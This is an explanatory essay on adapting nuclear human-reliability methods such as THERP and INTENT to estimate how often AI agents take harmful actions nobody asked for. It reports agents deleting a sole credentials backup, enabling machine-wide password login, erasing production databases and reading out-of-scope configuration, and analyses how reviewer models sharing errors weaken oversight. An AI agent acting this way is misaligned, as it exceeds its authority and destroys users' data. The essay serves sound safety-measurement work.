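# Using nuclear human-reliability methods to estimate how often AI agents take harmful actions nobody asked for

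## What human reliability analysis estimates, and which agent actions are in question

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a set of methods engineers use to identify the human errors that matter to an accident and estimate their probability. It grew out of the first risk studies of American nuclear plants in the 1960s. *Human Reliability Analysis* (Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues, 2009) describes how early practitioners treated the operator much like any other machine component with some chance of failing.

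AI agents are programs that carry out work on a computer with little supervision, and they sometimes do damage that nobody asked for. Developers, regulators and users want to know how often this happens. Nuclear analysts have spent more than forty years estimating how often people do comparable things. Whether their methods can help depends on what those estimates mean and which agent actions are being counted.

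### Event trees and human error probabilities

An HRA is normally one input to a larger model, the probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which estimates accident frequencies by combining equipment failures and human errors. In the United States, a PSA is called a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). It is usually built around event trees, diagrams that start from a disturbance and branch at each point where a safeguard either works or fails.

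The *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates this with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event. If the main chute works, the jumper floats to the ground. If it fails, the jumper floats to the ground if the reserve works and becomes a casualty if it doesn't. In a reactor, the initiating event might be the loss of a feedwater pump, the branch points are whether each cooling system works, and the bad outcome is damage to the core.

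Each branch point has a set of causes. The reserve chute may stay packed because the rip cord breaks, the automatic opener has a dead battery, or the jumper never pulls the cord. The last of these is a human error, and it enters the tree as one more cause with its own probability.

In an invented example, the main chute fails once in 1,000 jumps. When it does, the reserve fails mechanically once in 1,000 times, and the jumper fails to pull the cord once in 100. The chance that the reserve then stays shut is about 0.001 + 0.01 = 0.011, and the chance of a casualty on any one jump is 0.001 × 0.011, or about 1.1 in 100,000. Failure to pull the cord accounts for ten-elevenths of that, so a better-made reserve would hardly help. A club that makes 10,000 jumps a year should expect 0.11 casualties a year, or roughly one every nine years. The figure per jump is a probability, and the figure per year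 is a frequency. People often use the two words interchangeably, which the NRC calls incorrect because only a frequency has a unit of time.

The 1 in 100 is a human error probability (HEP), which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for that error under stated conditions. Only jumps in which the main chute fails count as opportunities here. The conditions might be a trained jumper in daylight, and a novice at night would have a different HEP for the same act. Analysts also report how uncertain the estimate is, often as an error factor, which is the 95th percentile divided by the median. If the median is 0.01 and the error factor is 5, the analyst sees a 5% chance that the true value is above 0.05.

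Spreads of that size are unsurprising because data on human performance are scarce. A group at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency identified this scarcity as a significant challenge in 2004. The agency's *Establishing the Appropriate Attributes in Current Human Reliability Assessment Techniques* (2015) later evaluated a dozen methods for supplying human error probabilities to probabilistic safety assessments.

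### Omission, commission and two generations of methods

An error of omission is a failure to do something the situation requires. The NRC gives the example of maintenance staff who do not restore a system after working on it, which leaves it unavailable when the plant needs it.

An error of commission is an inappropriate action that disables a needed function or worsens the situation. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, emergency pumps started automatically and forced water into a reactor that was losing coolant through a stuck valve. The operators saw a high water level on one instrument and concluded that the system was overfilling. They cut the flow back, and part of the core melted.

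*Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2000) distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission by their consequences. An error of omission leaves the equipment as it was, while an error of commission leaves a component, system or function unavailable. The NRC defines errors of commission slightly differently and includes doing a required task wrongly. It also excludes malevolent behaviour from "human error", so sabotage needs a separate analysis.

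The parachute tree shows why errors of commission are hard to include in a PSA. The tree includes pulling the reserve cord because the jumper is supposed to do it. It has no branch for a jumper who mistakes a twisted but flyable main canopy for a failed one and cuts it away. An analyst has to think of that act before estimating its probability, and there is no limit to the number of acts that nobody requires.

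Adhikari and colleagues consider the split between errors of omission and commission too simple, given what psychologists know about stress, training, group behaviour and organisational culture. They also regard "error" as partly a social judgement, and their own figures support this. In 61 failures of drinking-water supply they counted 172 distinct error conditions, of which they attributed 38% to human error and 36% to latent design errors. The human share rises from 38% to 74% if design errors, which people also make, are counted as human error.

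By convention, HRA methods fall into two generations. In *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, Bell and Holroyd (2009) reviewed 72 tools for the British safety regulator and judged 17 potentially useful. In the first-generation methods they describe, the analyst breaks a task into parts, gives each part a probability of error, adjusts those probabilities for conditions such as time pressure, equipment design and stress, and combines the results. The best-known example is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which has printed tables of error rates.

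Second-generation methods, such as ATHEANA, CREAM and the French method MERMOS, date from the 1990s and emphasize context and how the operator understands the situation. ATHEANA, for example, includes a search for circumstances that make a particular wrong action likely. According to *New methods for human reliability analysis*, second-generation methods were developed because the unsafe acts in real accidents did not resemble those in earlier analyses.

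Bell and Holroyd reported in 2009 that the second-generation methods still lacked empirical validation, and that only one of the four most notable, MERMOS, was in regular use, at Electricité de France, which developed it. The two generations also overlap, since THERP, a first-generation method, provides probabilities for some errors of commission too.

### The agent actions in question

A tool-using AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software that executes its choices. When a user types a request, the model produces a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The software executes the command and returns the output, and the model produces another command. This continues until the model produces a final answer or the software stops it. The whole process, from request to end, is called a run. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenHands work mostly through files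 and a command line, while computer-use agents use a screen, mouse and keyboard. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that such an agent keeps processing text it generated itself, which gives it repeated chances to drift into something undesirable.

An unrequested harmful action is a harmful act that an agent takes through its tools and nobody with authority asked for or approved. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave four coding agents a casual request to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, but three of the four agents also deleted an old-looking backup that held the only copy of a live system's credentials. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, describe an agent that was supposed to set up one restricted account on a computer but switched on password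 login for the whole machine, which allowed a weaker form of access.

AI agents have also taken such actions outside the laboratory. Qu and colleagues cite a Replit coding agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025, and a Cursor agent that in 2026 erased the production database of the company PocketOS and the backup on the same storage volume.

An agent can overreach and still complete its task, as the one that deleted the credentials did when it cleared away the rubbish. *SNARE* (2026), a method for generating test scenarios of this sort, therefore scores every run separately for task completion and overreach. In one run, the agent read the files the job required, then opened a settings file outside the job's scope and wrote the address of a production database into its output.

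The definition also excludes harmful actions that someone requested and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file and the agent follows them. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark of everyday hazards such as allergies and drug interactions, similarly divides the field into misuse, injection, and harm under benign instructions.

Published definitions of this last category differ slightly, which affects the counts. Qu and colleagues count any unauthorised action that changes the system or reads a file listed as sensitive, even if no damage follows. Jones and colleagues count an unsafe act only if the agent visibly worked towards it, using the agent's written reasoning as imperfect evidence. They would therefore exclude an agent clicking Delete when it meant to click Save, although an HRA would include the equivalent slip by an operator.

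*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, studies "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning that a model acts on its own in ways that violate norms or human intentions. The paper avoids the word "misaligned" because it suggests that the model's values are to blame, and the observations often allow other explanations. Some of the test cases take the form of omissions, in which the model fails to send an email that an employee requested or to escalate a security incident. A nuclear analyst would classify these separately from the deleted credentials.

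### What a rate has to state

A usable estimate of how often agents take harmful actions gives the rate per run, per hour or per opportunity, and specifies the severity, model and setting. Omitting any of these can change the estimate by a factor of a hundred.

Suppose a company's logs cover 10,000 runs and 5,000 hours of work by one agent. In 200 of the runs, the agent came across a valuable file that looked like rubbish. It deleted the file in 20 of them, and in 2 of those 20 no backup existed. The company could truthfully report a rate of 10% (deletions per opportunity), 0.2% (deletions per run), 4 deletions per 1,000 hours, or 0.02% (permanent losses per run).

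The 10% is a conditional rate, the probability of the action given that the context has occurred, and is the quantity most like an HEP. The exposure is the share of runs in which the context occurs, here 2%. Multiplying the two gives the rate per run, 10% × 2% = 0.2%.

Test results are usually reported as percentages without the exposure. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Code on pairs of tasks that were identical except for a passage spelling out what the user had consented to. The agent overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the passage and 17.1% without it. The rate also depended on the software around the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across agent products and was lowest in OpenHands, which asks the user before continuing.

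The 17.1% is the rate of overeager runs when a scenario contains a trap, not the share of ordinary jobs that end in harm. Every scenario in the benchmark contains a trap, because the researchers admitted only tasks on which a scripted reckless agent sets off traps that a cautious one avoids. Ordinary work might contain such a trap in one of every ten jobs or one of every ten thousand. The percentage also doesn't measure severity. A run counts as overeager if it sets off at least one trap, whether the agent reads a private file or destroys the only copy of the credentials.

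Järviniemi and colleagues' first test environments typically produced no unsanctioned behaviour, so the researchers modified them until some appeared. Absolute rates from environments modified in this way are weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The researchers instead report how much each condition raises or lowers the rate, mainly because changes in behaviour help distinguish between rival explanations. *SEAM* also does not compare absolute harm rates between benchmarks, because the categories of harm differ.

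### Why the nuclear experience may carry over

An error of commission and an unrequested harmful action are both acts that nobody had listed as a step to perform, but that seemed right given the actor's reading of the situation. The operators at Three Mile Island believed there was too much water, and the agent that deleted the credentials treated them as an old file in an untidy folder. This similarity is the reason to think nuclear methods might apply to agents.

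Bellay and colleagues go further and look for shared causes. They take the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve causes of human error used in safety training, and propose a counterpart in agents for each. Fatigue corresponds to a task that needs more context than the agent can process, pressure to a preference for speed over accuracy, and norms to habits from training that conflict with local policy. These are analogies without measured rates, and some are looser than others. Stress, for example, corresponds to an environment that changes faster than the model can respond. Bellay and colleagues also warn that small changes in the input can produce large changes in behaviour, which is a problem for anyone hoping to draw up a table of agent error rates. The consent passage in Qu and colleagues' experiment is an example of such a change.

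Data is also easier to collect for agents than for control-room crews in most respects. No one can put a crew through thousands of accidents, whereas Järviniemi and colleagues collected more than 600,000 samples from 23 models. But those samples come from artificial settings, and an agent's working environment has no equivalent of a reactor's catalogue of initiating events and their frequencies.

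Error rates for nuclear operators are of no use for AI agents, because we can't infer a model's chance of deleting a file from an operator's chance of misreading a gauge. But the methods used to estimate those rates may be useful. They include dividing a task into steps, adjusting a base rate for conditions, searching for dangerous situations, questioning experts, and counting events against exposure. These are separate techniques, so any one of them could work for agents even if the others fail.

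## THERP: dividing a task into steps with tabulated error rates

THERP is the oldest of the nuclear methods, and most later ones extend it or try to fix its weaknesses. Alan Swain of Sandia Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, presented an early version in 1962. His group spent the 1960s collecting error data, mainly for the assembly of nuclear weapons (Boring, *Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis*, 2012). They then adapted the method to reactors, and the final handbook appeared in 1983.

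### A worked analysis

*A Procedure for Conducting a Human Reliability Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Bell and Swain, 1983) works through one case from beginning to end, in which operators must follow an emergency procedure to cool down a reactor that is losing coolant through a small leak.

The analyst first visits the plant and has an operator talk through the procedure, until the analyst could nearly perform it. The talk-through is needed because the steps depend on how operators see the job. For example, the procedure lists four valves to throttle, but the operators treat them as one action, so they would forget all four or none. For each step, the analyst then lists the likely errors, such as skipping it, misreading a dial, choosing the wrong switch or turning the right switch the wrong way. The analyst leaves out errors that the hardware rules out, such as choosing the wrong valve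 in a stairwell that has only one.

Bell and Swain listed 27 errors for the control room. They put these on an HRA event tree, which resembles the parachute tree but forks at each human step, with success on the left and error on the right. They followed only the path on which everything goes right, so each error ended its own branch. The engineers who modeled the plant then judged that nine of the errors would make the system fail. Bell and Swain set two more aside for separate study because of Three Mile Island. Both involved throttling the emergency injection of water, as the operators there had wrongly done.

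Each error then gets a nominal HEP from the handbook's tables. The nominal HEP is 0.01 for leaving out one step of a long written procedure without tick boxes, 0.006 for misreading a chart recorder, and 0.001 for misreading a digital display. The tables also give an error factor, which is 3 for most of these errors. The nominal value is a median, and dividing and multiplying it by the error factor gives a range, which is 0.002 to 0.018 for the chart recorder.

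The nominal values assume experienced staff working under normal conditions. Bell and Swain treat a coolant leak as moderately stressful, so they double the error rates for simple steps and multiply the rates by five for steps that need continuous attention, such as tracking the pressure. They also judge that a second operator in the room, who is mostly busy directing a colleague by telephone, would catch about half of the first operator's errors.

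| Error | Nominal | With stress | After the second operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a step (three steps, each) | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0102 |
| Misread the pressure chart | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.0155 |
| Misread the digital temperature display | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| Misread the pressure-temperature graph | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0263 |
| Misread the water tank's level | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.0076 |
| Choose the wrong valve switches, or turn them the wrong way (each) | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

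The chance of avoiding all nine errors is the product of the nine success probabilities, about 91.8%, which leaves an 8.2% chance of failure.

The last adjustment is for recovery. An alarm sounds when the water tank runs low, so an operator who has forgotten to watch the tank gets another chance. Even with ten alarms sounding, the handbook gives only a 5% chance of missing this one. Including the alarm lowers the total to 7.3%. Analysts often postpone this step because recovery can only lower the estimate, so they can skip it for accident sequences that are already negligible.

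Bell and Swain also estimate that replacing the chart recorder with a digital meter and making the graph easier to read would cut the failure probability from 7.3% to 4.2%. THERP is better suited to comparisons like this than to absolute rates. In their draft *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) considered their probabilities adequate for comparing equipment and procedures within a plant, and for "gross comparisons among plants".

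### Where the error rates came from

Few of THERP's error rates came from reactors. Bell and Swain say most were extrapolated from other work that calls for similar behaviour. *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, an NRC training course by Kelly and Boring (2009), lists the sources as control rooms, bomb-building, chemical processing and expert estimation. The draft handbook also lists field studies and laboratory experiments with artificial tasks.

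The ranges around the error rates also come from judgement, and Bell and Swain warn against reading them as statistical confidence limits. The analyst must also judge which table row fits each step. The tables are weakest on errors of thought, such as misinterpretation and bad decisions, because there was little information on them. Most rows concern following rules. For diagnosis, the handbook instead uses a model in which the chance of failure depends on the time since the first clear sign of trouble.

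Swain expected better data to replace these values. He told Boring that the tables "were not written in stone" and that he was disappointed by the lack of research to improve them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since assembled a broader collection, IDHEAS-DATA, which draws on plant records, simulators and published experiments but still includes expert judgement.

### How one failure makes the next more likely

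Suppose a step and the check on it each fail 3 times in 1,000. If the failures are unrelated, both happen 9 times in a million. But a checker may trust the colleague who did the work, or be misled by the same bad label. In THERP, the analyst therefore estimates how likely the check is to fail given that the step has failed. To do this, the analyst chooses one of five levels of dependence and uses it to adjust *p*, the check's basic probability of failure.

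| Dependence | Chance that the check fails, given that the step failed | With *p* = 0.003 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *p* | 0.003 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*)/20 | 0.053 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*)/7 | 0.145 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| High | (1 + *p*)/2 | 0.502 | 1.5 × 10⁻³ |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Moderate dependence makes the double failure about 48 times as likely as it would be if the step and the check were independent. It also makes the checker's own skill nearly irrelevant, since a checker who errs a tenth as often (*p* = 0.0003) lowers the probability of double failure by less than 2%. A substantial improvement requires making the check more independent of the step.

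Yang and Park (2026) point out in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that all five formulas have the form *a* + (1 − *a*)*p*, where *a* is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can think of *a* as the share of cases in which the second failure follows automatically from the first. In the rest, the checker fails at the usual rate, *p*.

The values of *a* had no documented basis. The handbook recommended revising them as data came in, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. Yang and Park estimated *a* from student operators' errors on a simulator and got values from about 20% to 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials, out of 12 to 16, in which both actions failed, so the spread may be mostly noise.

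### A table of error rates for agents

Building such a table for an AI agent would be easy in some ways. A developer could run the agent 10,000 times on a standard step, such as picking the right record from several similar ones, and count the errors. A true rate of 0.003 would produce about 30 errors, enough to estimate the rate to within about 40%, which is much tighter than THERP's factor of three. The table would need separate entries for each combination of model and software, because Qu and colleagues' rates varied so much between agent products. It would also need updating with every release, but the developer could meet both needs by paying for more runs.

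The bigger problem is that the harmful act is usually not a step in the task. Tidying a folder, for example, breaks down into listing the files, inspecting them, deciding which are rubbish, deleting those and reporting back. Deleting the only copy of the credentials can just about be classed as choosing the wrong file at the deletion step. But the agent meant to delete that file because it had mistaken it for rubbish. This is an error of interpretation, the kind that THERP's tables cover least.

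Other cases don't fit THERP at all, such as Jones and colleagues' agent that switched on password login for a whole machine. Its task was to set up one restricted account, and no sensible breakdown of that task contains a step where this error could occur. An analyst who had heard of the incident could add a row for it, but the agent could also have changed countless other settings.

Bell and Swain acknowledge the same gap for reactors. Analysts mostly ask whether operators follow a directive correctly, and only occasionally consider acts outside the procedure. When an operator might choose a wrong switch, the analysis usually doesn't predict which switch it will be or what it will do to the plant. A control panel at least has a fixed number of switches, whereas an agent with a command line can compose new commands. (Nuclear analysts did later reuse THERP's values for errors of commission,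 but they had to identify the acts by other means first.)

A developer could add one row to the table for "does something else harmful" and estimate its rate by counting harmful acts over whole runs. The figure might well be useful, but it would lack the main benefit of THERP, which is that the error rate for a step can be carried over from one task to another. The rate for "something else" depends on what the agent happens to have access to, such as whether the folder contains a valuable file that looks like rubbish. Kelly and Boring mention a similar shortcut, putting a number on the whole task without modelling its parts, as a common misuse of the method.

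### Agents and reviewers built on similar models

THERP's treatment of dependence between errors is more useful for agents than its tables of error rates. A developer can have a second model review an agent's actions before the software executes them. If the reviewer is the same model as the agent, or has similar training, it may well misjudge the same actions.

Suppose an agent attempts a harmful action in 1% of runs, and the reviewer, considered on its own, misses 10% of such actions. With zero dependence between the two, 0.1% of runs end in harm. With moderate dependence, 0.23% do. With high dependence, the figure is 0.55%, so the reviewer prevents 45% of the harm instead of 90%.

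Recent measurements of correlated errors suggest that the higher levels of dependence are more realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models' answers to the same questions. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and agreed even more often over all questions. They must therefore get almost exactly the same questions wrong, which is complete dependence. According to the paper, the two have no known publicly stated link, so buying the reviewer from another company doesn't guarantee independence. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

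*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, and the best single model scored 90.5%. All the models failed together on 1.6% of the questions, and the best one failed on 9.5%, so when the best model was wrong, any other given model was also wrong at least 17% of the time (1.6/9.5). The real share is probably higher, because this minimum counts only the questions that every model failed.

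*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini over 568 questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual figure for human forecasters. The 0.77 does not convert directly into a THERP dependence level, because THERP's *a* equals the correlation between two yes-or-no failures when they are equally common, and these are errors in numerical forecasts. A direct conversion would put the models between high and complete dependence, but part of the correlation comes from the questions themselves. For example, two forecasters who both answer 50% will be wrong by the same amount in the same direction, whatever the outcome and however different the forecasters are.

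None of these studies had one model review another's actions. The 87% and 99.87% figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they don't measure how often a reviewer errs when the agent has erred. Judging a proposed command is also a different task from answering an exam question, and may be easier. Still, high dependence seems a reasonable starting assumption for a reviewer built on the same or a similar model, with complete dependence as the pessimistic case. Assuming low dependence would require specific evidence. Bell and Swain also chose high dependence for two operators in one control room.

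The level also depends on what the reviewer sees. In a newer dependence method from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the analyst works out how the first failure changes the circumstances of the later action and recalculates the probability that the later action fails. If the agent describes the credentials as "an old backup" in its summary, a reviewer that opens the file is more likely to catch the mistake than one that reads only the summary and so starts from the agent's error. A simple software rule against deleting any file without a second copy doesn't rely on a model's judgement, much as the low-level alarm in the reactor doesn't rely on the operator's memory.

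Developers could measure dependence directly with Yang and Park's formula, *a* = (*m* − *wk*)/(*w*(1 − *k*)). Here *w* is the number of harmful actions by the agent, *m* is the number the reviewer let through, and *k* is the reviewer's miss rate on harmful actions unrelated to the agent. If the reviewer lets through 110 of an agent's 200 harmful actions, but only 10% of a comparable set written by people, then *a* = (110 − 20)/(200 × 0.9) = 0.5, which is high dependence.

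Two hundred harmful actions would be far better evidence than one or two double failures by students. However, it is difficult to make the harmful actions written by people comparable to the agent's own. If they are easier to spot, *k* will be too low and the estimate of dependence too high.

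## Why errors of commission were hard to quantify

THERP's tables cover slips such as turning the wrong switch by mistake, but they hardly cover deliberate actions taken for a bad reason, such as the Three Mile Island operators' decision to cut back the emergency water. Nuclear analysts found these deliberate actions the hardest errors of commission to quantify. They could not list the actions in advance and had little data on them, and a single faulty gauge could change what a crew decided to do.

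### An open-ended list of wrong actions

In 1975, workers at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a burning candle to check a cable shaft for air leaks. They sealed one leak, but when they checked again, air was still rushing through a remaining gap, and the candle set the shaft on fire. Mosneron-Dupin, Reer and colleagues (1997), in *Human-centered modeling in human reliability analysis*, suggest that the workers had become less vigilant because the first check had gone well. They also quote the THERP handbook, which gives the candle as an example of why "no one can predict unlikely extraneous acts by plant personnel". According to the handbook, a skilled analyst with enough time should still find most of the likely errors.

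*Errors of Commission in HRA* (He, Andersson and colleagues, 2018) repeats an earlier observation that the set of possible actions is "virtually unlimited", so analysts have to look for reasons why a crew might act wrongly. Most unrequired acts are also harmless, such as smoking a cigarette or scratching one's nose, which are examples from the THERP handbook. The analyst therefore has to work out which acts could damage the plant, and in what circumstances.

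A single mistake can also include an act that the event tree leaves out. Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues count starting pump A instead of pump B as two failures, because the operator fails to start pump B and also starts a pump that wasn't required. The tree often covers only the failure to start pump B.

### Decisions that depend on small details

Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues belonged to EARTH, a group that French, German and Dutch specialists formed in 1993 to work on this problem. They introduced the term "decision-based unrequired action" for an operator's intentional act that the situation doesn't call for and that makes the plant less safe. They found "error of commission" too broad because it also covers accidental acts such as brushing against a valve control, which caused a leak at the German plant Obrigheim in 1972.

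At Three Mile Island, for example, the automatic injection of water would have controlled the loss of coolant if the operators had left it alone. An analyst studying that accident would worry about too little water in the reactor, but the operators were trying to avoid too much. To predict what they did, the analyst would have had to ask what else a crew might be trying to prevent.

Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues argue that most methods treat the operator as someone who passively responds to signals about the prescribed task. In one study of a German research reactor, the analysts assumed that after a leak the staff would first prepare a backup supply of water. They learned from talking to the operators that the staff would first switch off the blaring alarm and rescue colleagues from the reactor hall.

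A decision can also depend on one instrument. Dougherty's *Human errors of commission revisited* describes a small loss of coolant at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska in July 1992. The procedure allowed the crew to stop the injection pumps if four conditions held, including that the water was at least 20°F below its boiling point. The pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, which made this margin look sufficient. Two other gauges were on a back panel, out of the crew's sight. The crew shut down two of the three pumps.

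The plant's technical adviser eventually traced the mismatch between the gauges and reported it. But the plant was running a mixed crew over a holiday weekend, and the senior operator believed the colleague at the panel rather than the adviser, who came from a different team. The mistake had negligible consequences. With an accurate gauge, the same people following the same procedure would presumably have left the pumps running.

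Deliberate errors are also harder to recover from than slips such as pressing the wrong button, which the person may notice at once. Someone who did what they intended has no reason to look again. In most of the cases Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues considered, an outsider had to correct the mistaken intention.

### Few errors on record

Analysts had few counts of wrong decisions or of the opportunities to make them. Gertman, Blackman and colleagues (1992), in *INTENT*, searched a computerised data bank of nuclear error rates and found no errors of intention. They then went through more than 250 reports that plants had filed on human errors between 1985 and 1990. These described deliberate errors, such as rewiring a breaker in violation of the procedure. But plants file reports only on events that meet a reporting threshold, so the reports don't show how often staff made the same choice without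 consequences, or chose correctly.

It can even be unclear whether an event is an error of commission or an error of omission. Dougherty points out that the event at Fort Calhoun fits either label. The crew stopped pumps that should have kept running, which is an error of commission, but they also failed to increase the flow of water when the margin was too low, which is an error of omission.

Simulators could not make up for the lack of data. One published estimate puts the probability of wrongly stopping the injection pumps at 5.4 × 10⁻⁵, or about once in 18,500 opportunities. A plant that simulated the accident every day would see this error on average about once every 50 years, and its crews would learn to expect the accident long before then.

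Gertman and colleagues relied on expert judgment for their method, INTENT, which lists 20 errors of intention. These include solving the less serious of two faults and misdiagnosing a fault because its symptoms resemble another's. Seven specialists estimated the probability of each error under the best and worst conditions they could imagine. For bypassing a procedure when the consequences could be catastrophic, the combined estimates were 6 × 10⁻⁵ under the best conditions and 0.075 under the worst.

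To place a particular plant between these bounds, the analyst rates 11 conditions, such as training and workload, from 1 (bad) to 5 (good). Multiplying each rating by a weight from the experts and adding the results gives a score *x* between 100 and 500. The error probability is then

HEP = exp[*μ* + *σ* Φ⁻¹((500 − *x*)/400)],

where *μ* is the average of the logarithms of the two bounds, *σ* is the difference between those logarithms divided by 3.29, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. A score of 300 gives the geometric mean of the bounds, and worse conditions give a higher probability.

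In the worked example, staff at a poorly run plant make rough calculations instead of using the formulas in the procedure. The experts' bounds are 0.0016 and 0.047, the score is 257, and the result is 0.011. The example uses the weights listed for a different error. With the correct weights, the score is 263 and the result is still 0.011, because the weights are so similar that they have little effect. The result depends mostly on the experts' bounds and the analyst's ratings.

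Nobody could check those bounds. Gertman and colleagues had considered a more structured way of questioning the experts, but it required comparable tasks with known error rates, and they couldn't find any. They recommended using the numbers with care until field data could replace them. Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues later objected that INTENT's weighting lacked a justification and that many of its links between conditions and errors lacked a theoretical explanation.

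The alternatives were no better. One earlier rule of thumb set the rate for errors of commission at a tenth of the rate for omissions, and the rate for errors of intention at a tenth of that. An omission rate of 0.01 would therefore imply a rate of 0.0001 for errors of intention, whereas INTENT's lower bounds average about 0.01 and its upper bounds about 0.1. Part of the gap may arise because INTENT's rates are conditional on a crew already being in a difficult situation. Gertman and colleagues believed such situations were rare, but INTENT does not estimate how rare.

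### What the first-generation estimates assumed

Some plant studies did quantify errors of commission using first-generation methods. *Review of advances in human reliability analysis of errors of commission* (Reer, 2008) collected nine of these estimates. In the table, "safety injection" means the emergency supply of water to the reactor.

| Wrong action | Study | Probability | What drove the estimate |
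|---|---|---|---|
| Stop safety injection after a loss of coolant | French, 1990 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁵ | Simulator data on following the procedure, reduced for chances to correct the error |
| Stop safety injection after a loss of coolant | Swiss pilot | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | THERP values for following the procedure under stress, reduced for chances to correct the error |
| Cut back feedwater and prevent the pumps from restarting | Swiss pilot | 6.2 × 10⁻⁴ | As above, plus misleading readings when a backup system fails late |
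| Shut off the reactor coolant pumps' cooling water | Swiss pilot | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | THERP values under stress, with chances to correct the error |
| Switch too early to water collected in the sump | German | 10⁻² | A rough value for screening |
| Start a reactor coolant pump while its cooling is impaired | Swiss pilot | 1.2 × 10⁻² | A potentially misleading procedure and a conflicting goal, preventing a steam bubble |
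| Stop emergency cooling through the relief valve | British, 1994 | 2 × 10⁻² | Unfamiliarity and conflicting objectives, with no allowance for correction |
| Close off a steam generator's relief valve | French, 1990 | 0.2 | Counts from simulator exercises, where crews may respond out of habit |
| Dilute the water in the primary circuit | Finnish, 1996 | 0.4 | No emergency procedure, and stress |

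The highest value is about 7,400 times the lowest. Part of that gap comes from real differences between the acts. For example, the Finnish analysts were considering dilution (adding water without boron, the element that restrains the chain reaction) by a crew that had no emergency procedure to follow. But the values also depend on the analysts' assumptions, and are high where they identified a specific reason for the crew to go wrong and low where they assumed that the instruments and procedures would mostly help.

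The two lowest estimates are doubtful partly because the Swiss analysts based them on THERP values for reading displays and following procedures. Those values describe errors such as misreading a gauge or skipping a line. Reer considers it uncertain whether they also apply to someone who reads everything correctly but makes a bad decision.

The allowance for correction is another weak point. In an invented example, a crew misapplies the procedure 1 time in 100, misses a contrary reading 1 time in 10, and ignores a colleague's objection 1 time in 20. Multiplying these gives 5 × 10⁻⁵, close to the published values. But a crew convinced that the reactor has too much water may dismiss both the reading and the colleague. Under THERP's formula for high dependence, the two corrections fail 55% and 52.5% of the time, which raises the total nearly 60-fold, to about 0.003. The Swiss study did allow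 for dependence, so its estimate doesn't contain the full error, but the level of dependence was itself a judgement.

The most serious problem is that each estimate covers only the nominal context, in which the instruments work and the procedure fits the accident. Suppose the Swiss figure of 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ is exactly right for that context, but a gauge misleads the crew in 1 of every 1,000 such accidents, and half of those crews then stop the pumps. The misleading gauge alone contributes 0.001 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴, about eight times the nominal estimate, so even a perfect analysis of the nominal context would miss most of the risk.

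Stopping safety injection was also a plausible error. According to Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues, the French utility EDF included it in its risk study because of experience on simulators. EDF's probability estimate is also near the bottom of the range specialists consider credible for any human error. Reer cites proposals for a minimum between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

### What regulators ask for

For a long time, most plant studies left out errors of commission. In 1992 the NRC began a project to improve human reliability analysis, including how to represent these errors. Dougherty, in *Context and human reliability analysis*, called the issue a "recognized omission" from recent examinations of American plants. Reer reported in 2008 that guidelines for probabilistic safety assessment still didn't require comprehensive treatment of errors of commission made after an accident has begun, because of problems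 with the methods.

Guidance has since become somewhat more demanding, though unevenly, as a review for a group of Nordic plant operators and regulators shows. American good-practice guidance from 2005 recommends that future studies address errors of commission, or at least search for conditions that make them more likely. British guidance expects operators to analyse systematically how staff might misdiagnose an accident, and to model the credible cases. Swiss plants must state whether they have identified any errors of commission and discuss the consequences and possible countermeasures for any they find. The main American standard for risk assessments and the Swedish and Finnish rules had no specific requirement for these errors.

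Practice was just as mixed. A 2017 survey by He and colleagues covered 18 nuclear organisations, 17 of which answered the question about errors of commission made after an accident has begun. Four modelled the errors and their effects explicitly. Seven included them in their error probabilities, but it was unclear whether they considered the effects on the plant. Six left them out. Twelve of the 18 thought their treatment of these errors should or could be improved.

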